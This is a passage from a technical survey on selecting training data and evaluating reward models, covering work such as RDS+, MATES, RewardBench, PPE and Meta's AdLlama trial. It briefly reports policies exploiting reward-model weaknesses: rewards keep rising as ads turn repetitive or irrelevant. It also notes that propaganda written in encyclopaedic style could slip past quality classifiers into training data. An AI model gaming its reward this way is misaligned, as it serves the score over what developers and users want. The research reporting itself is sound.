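| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

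Perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection in all three settings, and NV-Embed did worse in the largest one. The random figures average three runs while the others come from single runs, so GTR's half-point lead over random selection in the last column is weak evidence that it is better. IFD and highest perplexity trail random selection by around 11 points in that column, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

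Choosing training data by a single quality score can improve a model on one task and make it worse on another. The model trained on the 326,000 examples chosen by IFD won 57.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat test, compared with 43.2% for the model trained on randomly selected data. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for the random-selection model. Selecting by perplexity or IFD over-represented particular sources in the pool, so a set that worked well for chat could lack examples the model needed for other tasks.

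RDS+ avoids this by selecting for each target task in turn. Training on 326,000 examples it selected, about 6% of the pool, matched training on the full pool, and training on more than a million did better. Ivison and colleagues tested only RDS+ and random selection at the largest sizes. Scoring the whole pool took a lot of computation, and when they included it, RDS+ was more compute-efficient than random selection only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

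The method also needs examples of what the model should be able to do. When the researchers gave it prompts from Arena-Hard instead of examples resembling the seven tests, the average score in the Llama 2 experiment barely fell, from 50.9 to 50.4, which they treat as a sign that the selected data generalises. But in a second experiment with Llama 3.1 and a different data pool, the same change lowered the average from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection.

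### Safety after fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning a model on data with no harmful content can still make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested whether reward models can select data that avoids this. They had five reward models score a collection of medical questions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on each reward model's 4,000 highest-scored and 4,000 lowest-scored examples. For every reward model, the highest-scored examples produced a safer model than the lowest-scored ones, although how safe depended on which reward model had chosen them. The test covered only one collection and one language model, and better results than with the lowest-scored examples don't show that selecting by score is safer than selecting at random.

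The reward models did less well at choosing between two versions of the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the answers in three collections as clearly structured lists, with instructions to keep the meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on each version and asked them 5,000 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe.

| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
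|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Medical, original | 15.3 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| Medical, reformatted | 4.5 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Python code, original | 4.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Science and mathematics, original | 3.7 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Science and mathematics, reformatted | 1.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

Reformatting lowered the unsafe share in eight of these nine comparisons and in all nine comparisons on a harder set of adversarial questions.

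The scores mostly moved in the opposite direction. Four of the five reward models gave lower scores to most of the reformatted medical answers (59% to 86%) and Python answers (61% to 92%). On science and mathematics, the same four lowered between 40% and 62% of the scores. The fifth, Internlm2, raised the scores of over 90% of the medical and Python answers, but only about half of those in science and mathematics. Internlm2 best matched the safety outcomes but had the worst RewardBench result of the five, so a team that chose its reward model by RewardBench would not have chosen it.

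The experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that reward models cannot identify the answers people prefer, because nobody asked people which version they preferred. A reward model could correctly score the original answer as more helpful to a reader even though the reformatted answer trains a safer model. The format may also not account for the whole effect, since a model with safety training rewrote the answers and its wording could have contributed.

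### How much the choice of reward model matters

*CROWDSELECT* compares reward models more directly. It used three models to rank the same collection of prompts and responses by score, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored examples. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results.

| Selected by | MT-Bench, highest-scored | MT-Bench, lowest-scored | Arena-Hard, highest-scored | Arena-Hard, lowest-scored |
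|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 6.51 | 4.04 | 83.2 | 57.8 |
| Skywork, Llama version | 6.68 | 4.01 | 77.4 | 52.6 |
| Skywork, Gemma version | 6.94 | 3.79 | 79.6 | 56.1 |

Training on randomly chosen examples led to scores of 6.33 on MT-Bench and 74.2 on Arena-Hard, lower than training on examples chosen by any of the three reward models. But ArmoRM's set scored the lowest of the three on MT-Bench and the highest on Arena-Hard. A team that compared the reward models on only one of these tests could easily have picked the wrong one for the other.

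The scores were also much more useful for excluding bad examples than for selecting good ones. Replacing random examples with the highest-scored ones raised the MT-Bench score by 0.2 to 0.6 points, while replacing them with the lowest-scored ones lowered it by 2.3 to 2.5 points.

A rule for selecting prompts by score that works for one kind of training may need to be reversed for another. RIP discards prompts whose responses differ widely in score. *CROWDSELECT*, by Li and colleagues, compared training on the prompts whose responses varied most in score with training on those whose responses varied least. The high-variance prompts gave better results on MT-Bench for all four language models trained, but results on Arena-Hard were mixed. The two findings need not conflict. RIP measured variation among one model's responses to messy prompts from real users, where wide variation can mean that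 the question is unclear. *CROWDSELECT* measured variation among 19 models of different ability on synthetic prompts, where it can mean that only the stronger models can answer the question. RIP also trained on pairs that included the worst response, while *CROWDSELECT* trained only on the best one.

### Quality filters for pretraining

Pretraining requires a much cheaper scorer, because it has to rate billions of web pages. Developers of many well-known models, including GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, used classifier-based quality filtering. It starts from a small trusted collection, such as Wikipedia or curated answers to questions, and has three steps:

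1. Turn each document into an embedding.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish trusted documents from ordinary web pages.
3. Score every web page by the probability that it came from the trusted collection, and keep the highest-scored share.

Developers usually explain the method as a way to find web pages that resemble the trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, argue that it does something else. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, then:

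score = p(trusted) / (p(trusted) + p(web))

Here p(trusted) and p(web) are how common a kind of document is in each collection. A kind that makes up 2% of both collections scores 0.5. Another that makes up 1% of the trusted collection but only 0.1% of the web scores 0.91. The filter ranks the second kind higher, although it is less common in the trusted collection, because it is much rarer on the web.

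To test this, they trained models with 350 million parameters on web pages filtered using one of five trusted collections. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, although the strictest filters did worse when the trusted collection was mathematical web pages. If the filter worked by imitation, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting text from the trusted collection. For every collection except the one made of ARC-Easy questions, the models' predictions improved only up to a point and then got worse. For two collections, models trained with the strictest filters predicted trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

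To explain this, Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted collection into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving at predicting the top tenth and became much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which looked most like ordinary web pages. The filter was in effect discarding part of the trusted collection too. They also tried sampling web pages to match a trusted collection of questions and answers as closely as possible. The resulting models were better at predicting the trusted text but less accurate on ARC-Easy.

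They claim that filtered web pages can be better training data than the trusted collection, even when the trusted collection is large enough to train on. They used a small collection to select the top 20% of web pages, and treated that selection as a new, very large trusted collection. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognise pages from this collection, and a model trained on the top 1% of web pages by the second classifier's score reached 53.8%. But the large trusted collection was also filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a loose filter with a much stricter one, and doesn't show that filtered pages would beat an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

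There is stronger evidence that these filters don't work by imitation than that they work by removing bad text. Accuracy often kept rising when only a small percentage of pages remained, and by then the filter must be discarding many acceptable pages along with the bad ones. Nait Saada and colleagues also show that the score is not a general measure of quality. They degraded text by shuffling the words in a varying share of documents. Models trained on cleaner versions mostly predicted even the dirtier versions better than models trained on those dirtier versions did. When they ranked text by the classifier's score instead, this pattern disappeared. They conclude that the filter mainly brings training data closer to the tests developers use.

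### What rewriting does to quality scores

A quality score may also depend on how a page presents its information. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructed to change only the presentation. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu, from 1.17 to 1.60 with NemoCurator Mixtral, and from 1.18 to 1.59 with NemoCurator Nemotron.

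At a threshold of 3, a common choice, the classifiers would have rejected the original but admitted the rewritten version of between 5% and just over 7% of the pages. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose least, but it was the worst of the three at a threshold of 4, still admitting about 1% of the rewritten pages. Its scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. Someone could exploit this to place propaganda in a training corpus by writing it in an encyclopaedic style.

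Part of the problem comes from the classifiers' training labels, which were scores assigned by a large language model. When human raters applied the same criteria to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

A rewritten page may still deserve its higher score. Rewriting can turn a jumble of menus and sentence fragments into readable prose, and other developers have rewritten web pages in this style to improve their training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment shows that style affects the scores, but they did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so it does not show whether the admitted pages would have made a model worse.

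### Learning from measured training effects

Scorers could instead learn directly from what an example does to the model. This is the approach that Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, took for pretraining. They pause training and take a sample of documents that the model has not yet seen. For each document, they train the current model on it for a single step and measure how the loss changes on a fixed set of reference tasks:

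effect = reference loss before the step - reference loss after the step

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the effect is 0.002. A negative effect means the document made the model worse. Measuring every document in the corpus this way would take far too much computation, so MATES fine-tunes BERT, a small language model, to predict the effect from the text, and uses it to score the rest of the corpus. It then samples 20% of the documents, favouring those with high predicted effects, and continues training. Every 10,000 steps it repeats the measurements and updates the scorer, because a document that helps early in training may not help later.

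This can improve the final model only if BERT predicts the measured effects well, and Yu and colleagues report that it does. Even perfect predictions might not be enough, because a document's effect in one training step may differ from its effect over a long run, and lower loss on the reference tasks may not mean better results on other tests. MATES also adds up the effects of separate documents as if they were independent, so two near copies of a useful document would both get high scores. Sampling documents instead of always taking the highest-scored ones preserves some variety but doesn't remove this problem.

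The final models test all of these assumptions together. The researchers trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each and measured average accuracy on nine tests.

| Selection | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| DSIR, resemblance to trusted text | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| QuRating, quality judged by a language model | 45.2 | 46.9 |
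| SemDeDup, removal of near-duplicates | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| MATES | 45.8 | 47.5 |

MATES had the best average at both sizes, beating random selection by 1.3 and 1.1 points. Removing near-duplicates without rating quality gained 0.7 points at both sizes, which suggests that redundancy matters a good deal. Deduplication did at least as well as QuRating, which relies on judgements from a much larger language model.

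These differences are small. If the errors on the nine tests are independent, the standard errors reported for each test imply a standard error of about 0.45 points for each average and about 0.64 for the difference between two averages. The gains over random selection are therefore about two standard errors for the smaller model and slightly less for the larger one. Comparing the models on the same questions probably makes the estimated difference more precise than this, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The lead of 0.4 to 0.6 points over removing duplicates is even weaker evidence.

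Measuring effects and scoring documents added 28% to the total computation for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one. Yu and colleagues report that MATES still reached a given accuracy with less than half the total computation of random selection. The extra computation should matter less for larger models, as long as a scorer as small as BERT can still predict which documents help them.

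## From a reward model's test scores to the results of training with it

Developers can only measure a reward model's effect directly by training a policy with it. To compare ten reward models this way, a team would have to train ten policies and pay people to compare their responses. Most teams instead look up each reward model's accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench, a widely used collection of response pairs, and train with one that scores well. Choosing a reward model this way only makes sense if a more accurate one tends to produce a better policy.

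A reward model that is more accurate on a benchmark might not give better results when used in training. A benchmark usually contains responses from many language models, whereas in training the reward model scores only responses from the policy being trained. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, while most reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between them as well.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

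Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human voters to test this link. They trained one policy with each of nine prominent reward models that had high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model's scores to build a separate DPO training set from these responses. The highest-scored response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models. The rest of the training was identical.

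Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of responses from these policies and three unmodified Llama models. The accuracy columns below give the share of pairs in which the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same language model.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy, average of five tests | Accuracy, mathematics | Arena score of the policy |
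|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best of the nine policies scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Four of the reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), produced policies that users liked no better than the starting model. InternLM2 20B was more accurate on average than InternLM2 7B, but the policy trained with it scored 31 points lower.

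Frick and colleagues then asked which test scores would have predicted the votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 12 metrics and 12 domains. Part of it uses 16,038 earlier human votes on responses from 20 leading language models. The rest uses prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses per prompt from a single model.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the training results. Spearman and Kendall correlations, which here measured whether a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the same order as people did, had almost no relation to those results. A reward model can get that ranking right on average while making many mistakes on individual pairs, and DPO learns from individual pairs.

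Accuracy in mathematics predicted the votes better than accuracy in any other domain with checkable answers. Correlations calculated from the published accuracies and Arena scores are 0.75 for mathematics, 0.49 for general knowledge, 0.41 for code, and about 0.15 for both instruction following and graduate-level science. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak.

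### What a sample of nine can establish

The main result is a correlation of 0.77 between the reward models' benchmark results and the later performance of the policies trained with them. With nine reward models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. More votes would make each policy's score more precise but would not add reward models to the comparison.

The ranking of metrics and domains is shakier still. The researchers correlated the votes with 74 combinations of metric and domain. Even if none of them had any real predictive value, about four would be expected to show a correlation stronger than 0.67 in one direction or the other. Single reward models also have a lot of influence. The correlation between average accuracy on the five tests and Arena score is 0.60 with all nine reward models and 0.33 without Athene 70B. (Frick and Li also helped develop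 the Athene models, though the voting was blind.)

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that pairwise accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing a reward model for DPO, at least with this starting model, but much weaker evidence that mathematics is a better test domain than code.

### Why RewardBench pointed the wrong way

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, so among these nine reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies. Frick and colleagues did not test why. With so few reward models, the correlation could be chance, or developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of such tuning, since results on RewardBench and *RewardBench 2* agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves, without tuning to either benchmark.

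The way researchers build the pairs may also matter. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *RM-Bench* that many benchmarks take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model could do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style, but that would help little when the same policy produced both responses.

The selection of reward models could also explain a good deal. All nine had high RewardBench scores, so the comparison could not show whether the benchmark identifies bad ones. Excluding bad reward models reverses the correlation in results from Malik and colleagues, who trained 17 policies by reinforcement learning. Three of their reward models had learned from preference data with deliberately reversed labels. The correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policy's final performance, calculated from their published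 results, is 0.81 across all 17 policies and -0.81 without those three.

The same reversal occurs with *RewardBench 2*, where the two correlations are 0.72 and -0.72, and the table shows why. The policy was Tulu 3 8B before any preference training, and its starting average on the nine tests in the last column was 54.1. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of seven tests.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
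|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark correctly identified the reward models with reversed labels. Among the nine in the first row, though, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. The reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine, 55.6, produced the best policy.

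The three reward models built from Llama Instruct were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but training with them barely improved the policy. This persisted when Malik and colleagues allowed the policy to move further from its starting point. They found a similar pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE, so using one of those benchmarks instead would not have solved the problem.

This loss arose within one model family, since Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in the training that followed. The researchers did not test a reward model from an unrelated family, because using one that divides text into different tokens is complicated. All three mismatched reward models came from the same Llama model, so the size of the loss may not generalise. The researchers advise taking the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's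 own line, rather than downloading the reward model itself.

### Predicting best-of-n

Benchmark scores have predicted performance better when the reward model is used only to choose among responses. *RewardBench 2* scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models, a far more precise estimate than any of the correlations with training results.

Accuracy at spotting factual errors correlated most strongly with average best-of-16 performance, and accuracy in mathematics was especially good at predicting results on mathematics and coding tests. Scores were less predictive in two other domains, which test whether a reward model notices off-topic answers and whether it gives similar scores to equally correct ones. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven best-of-16 tests measures those two abilities directly, so the weaker correlations don't show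 that the abilities are unimportant.

The 0.87 also comes from a favourable setting, because the researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the 16 responses. When they tried stronger models, so many responses were correct that choosing among them was a weaker test of the reward model. The benchmark could therefore predict best-of-n results less well for a team with a strong policy.

Results on RM-Bench, which uses pairs of responses that differ by subtle errors and vary in length and formatting, show a similar contrast. When a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model wrote the responses, reward models that scored higher on the benchmark also gave larger best-of-n gains on mathematics and coding problems. For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51).

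Those training results involve only four reward models. The p-values match a calculation with 12 data points, the number you would get by testing four reward models on three kinds of task. But 12 results from four reward models are not 12 independent observations, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers also used a different accuracy measure for code than for mathematics and safety. They give a reason, but being able to choose the measure makes it easier to find a good correlation.

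### Ten reward models with controlled errors

Publicly available reward models differ in size, training data and starting model all at once. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) removed most of these differences by training ten reward models from the same Llama model, each with a different share of its preference labels flipped. It then treated each one in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing it calculated the share of gain kept, a version of recovery that also works for trained policies. This is the gain in true reward from optimising the starting policy with the substitute, divided by the gain from optimising it with the true reward.

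The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that Malik and colleagues also used. The paper's abstract calls the relation weak, which seems too harsh for these figures. But substitutes with similar accuracy often gave quite different results, and under PPO the most accurate substitute typically produced roughly the second-best policy of the nine.

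These correlations may also be higher than a team would see in practice. Flipping labels at random mostly adds noise, but real reward models also have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, that a policy can learn to exploit. The 90 pairings also reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

Wen and colleagues also varied the test set to see which versions predicted the results best:

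- **Prompts.** For best-of-n, a test should cover the intended domain. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy in the other four domains managed only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics reached only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the responses to others. Rewriting the test prompts hardly affected the prediction for best-of-n if the meaning stayed the same, but the more prompts they rewrote, the worse it became for PPO.
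- **Quality of the responses.** For best-of-n, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to distinguish among better responses as training goes on.
- **Responses per prompt.** Using five responses instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

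Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. Taking the test responses from the policy's own model instead of a mixture of models raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

That last result is surprising, but the experiment's design may explain it. If reward models differ only in how noisy their labels were, the noisier ones should be worse on almost any responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead varied the responses used to train their reward models. The one trained without any of the policy's own responses was 76% accurate on other models' responses but only 59% accurate on the policy's, and it was a poor guide for training. A team comparing reward models from different developers is closer to this second situation, so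 it should test them on its own policy's responses.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem, which is that a reward model can put every response in the right order and still teach very slowly. Suppose a policy writes one of four responses to a prompt, each with probability 25%:

| Response | Human rating | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
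|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

Model 1 orders all six pairs correctly. Model 2 orders B and C incorrectly, so its accuracy is 83%. But the variance of its scores is 0.085, compared with 0.000125 for model 1.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Each training step changes it by:

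change in logit = learning rate × probability × (score - average score)

With a learning rate of 1, model 1 raises the logit of response A by 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004. Model 2 raises it by 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. One step raises the policy's average rating from 2.5 to 2.503 with model 1 and to 2.569 with model 2. Model 2, the less accurate one, improves the policy about 22 times as fast. It also gives its highest score to A, so training with it will eventually lead the policy to write A every time. If its error had been to score B above A, the policy would have ended up writing B, the second-best response, and model 1 would have produced the better policy in the long run.

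A team could speed up training with model 1 by multiplying its scores by 30, so scale alone isn't the problem. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On such a scale, a reward model's scores for this policy's responses have low variance if the model uses most of its range for distinctions that rarely arise among those responses, such as fluent text versus gibberish. The same reward model might separate another policy's responses well, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot detect this low variance.

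They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so it becomes ten times as long if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. GRPO would also remove most of the difference in the four-response example, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. The researchers nevertheless say the theory's implications hold in practice for GRPO.

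In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was trained separately with each of six reward models, and ArmoRM served as the true reward. One of the six was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together, which reduced their variance but preserved their order, so its accuracy stayed at 100%. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either alone, at 0.94.

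The negative figure for accuracy is due in large part to the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to be both accurate and slow. Some of the imperfect reward models beat ArmoRM for the first couple of passes, even though ArmoRM's scores were the measure of success. With longer training, their advantage faded, and overoptimisation could make the true reward start to fall.

High variance doesn't guarantee good training results either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest RewardBench score. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy being trained.

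This helps reconcile some of the other findings. In best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Frick and colleagues used scores only to decide which responses were chosen and rejected, so the size of the gaps between scores didn't matter there either, and accuracy predicted the results fairly well. PPO does use the size of the gaps, so low variance might explain why the reward models built from Llama Instruct did so little for the Tulu policy. Another possible explanation is that reward models slightly favour responses from the line of models they were built from, a bias Malik and colleagues observed.

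Before a long training run, a team can easily check for low variance in reward models' scores by sampling several responses per prompt from its policy, scoring them with each model, and comparing the spread after putting the scores on a common scale. This requires no human labels, although the team would still need some to measure accuracy.

### Testing a reward model against ranked policies

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), a newer method intended to avoid both the training run and the labels. The method automatically generates a series of policies, each guaranteed to be better than the one before, and measures how well the reward model's preferences match that order. Suppose a reward model gives three policies, ordered from worst to best, average rewards of 0.2,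 0.5 and 0.4. These rewards match the known order on two of the three pairs.

PPAC compares whole policies, which is closer to what a developer wants to know than a comparison of single responses. It also separates the reward model's quality from the effects of chance and tuning in a particular training run. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed existing measures in grid-based environments and continuous control tasks, such as moving a simulated body.

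They did not test PPAC on language models. Guaranteeing that each policy is better than the last seems much harder for a chatbot, because "better" depends on what users want. And if PPAC depends only on the order of the policies, it would not detect low variance.

### A field trial with a barely accurate reward model

All of these experiments measure policies with benchmarks, simulated rewards or volunteers' votes. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) measured what customers did. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. The researchers trained AdLlama, a new model for this tool, with a reward model that predicts clicks.

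The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of human-written ads. The ads in each pair differed only in their main text, and each had at least 2,000 views on Facebook. The ad with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, counted as the better one. On held-out pairs, the reward model picked the better ad only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

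The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of two models. Both were built from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained to imitate a curated set of ads, but only one, AdLlama, was then trained with reinforcement learning. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the increase, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

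A reward model that disagrees with the measured labels on 43% of pairs can still help in training, partly because the labels are noisy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the better text will have the higher measured rate only about 71% of the time. If every pair were like this, a reward model that scored 57% against the measured labels would be right about 67% of the time. Training also uses a very large number of scores, so random errors tend to cancel out, while a small but consistent preference for more effective wording adds up.

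Consistent errors also add up. Jiang and colleagues had to penalise length because the model's ads were getting too long. Even then, the reward kept rising after the text started to become repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. The 6.7% gain therefore reflects this whole procedure, and training for longer with only the first reward model might have given a worse result.

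The trial compared reinforcement learning with imitation, not one reward model with another, so it does not show that a more accurate reward model would have done better. Some of the gain may also have come from the number of ads rather than their wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more options when looking for the best performer. Clicks are also a stand-in for sales, which are what most advertisers want. The researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, and their main analysis covered clicks, views and the number of ads, but not purchases.

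## Agreement on new domains, languages and response styles

The reward model that Jiang and colleagues used to train AdLlama picked the better ad in 57% of pairs of human-written ads. During training it scored ads that AdLlama had written, and the 57% doesn't measure how well it ranked those. Most teams that use a learned scorer similarly check it on the data they have, then use it on something at least slightly different.

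### Four ways the data can change

A scorer learns cues, which are features that went along with good outcomes in its training data. Some cues are part of what makes a response good, such as a correct refund amount. Others merely tend to accompany good responses, and these can stop predicting quality when the data change in any of four ways:

- **New task prompts.** A scorer that learned from billing questions, where the best replies are short, may underrate good replies to technical questions, which need several steps. Liu and colleagues describe a scorer of mathematical reasoning steps that still worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.
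- **Responses from a different model.** If one model's longer solutions are usually its correct ones, a scorer may learn to favour length, then pick the wrong solutions from a model whose long answers are mostly padding. Razin, Wang and colleagues' reward model was much less accurate on responses from a policy it had not learned from.
- **New wording or language.** A scorer that learned to look for "refunded" may miss "we have returned your money", or the same sentence in French.
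- **A new criterion of quality.** Precise accounting terms may make a reply better for an accountant and worse for most customers. If the team starts grading for plain language, a scorer that learned to favour those terms will be wrong even though the prompts and responses are the same.

A scorer that had learned the old criterion perfectly would still score new prompts, responses and wording correctly, but it would fail under a new criterion because the right answers would be different.

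### Why agreement in one domain does not limit error in another

Suppose that in 90% of pairs of billing replies, but only 20% of pairs of delivery replies, the better reply is the one that cites the refund policy. One scorer scores replies higher if they cite the policy. Another scores replies on whether they are correct, and gets 90% of pairs right in both domains. Both scorers are 90% accurate on held-out billing pairs, but the first is only 20% accurate on delivery pairs. Collecting more billing pairs would not reveal this difference.

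A limit on the error exists only if the new domain contains the same kinds of pair as the old one. Suppose the scorer's error rate on each kind stays the same, and no kind is more than M times as common in the new domain. Then:

error in new domain ≤ M × error in old domain

In the example, pairs where citing the policy is misleading make up 10% of billing pairs and 80% of delivery pairs, so M is 8. The limit is 8 × 10% = 80%, which is exactly the error of the scorer that favours citations. If the new domain contains a kind of pair that never occurred in the old one, such as replies in another language, M has no upper limit and the formula gives no guarantee.

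### Translated prompts and responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, includes an early measurement of the effect of translation. They tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table averages the three languages.

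| Source text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

The drop to 65.69% came from translating the summaries, although the survey by Liu and colleagues attributes it to random word changes. Some of the drop may reflect translation errors rather than the change of language.

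In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues changed words in the source texts at random. Even completely random texts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than the researchers expected. A summary can't be checked against random words, so the model was probably judging the summaries partly without using the source text.

These figures are now mostly out of date. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four judges on RewardBench in 23 languages, using professional translations, and found that accuracy often exceeded 90%. *CroCo* (2026) likewise reports that newer scorers beat earlier ones on the translated benchmark. Training in several languages still helps. *mR3* (2025) found that reward models trained only on English did best on the English benchmark but fell behind on multilingual ones. Its own best model, trained on many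 languages, averaged 85.04% across both kinds of test.

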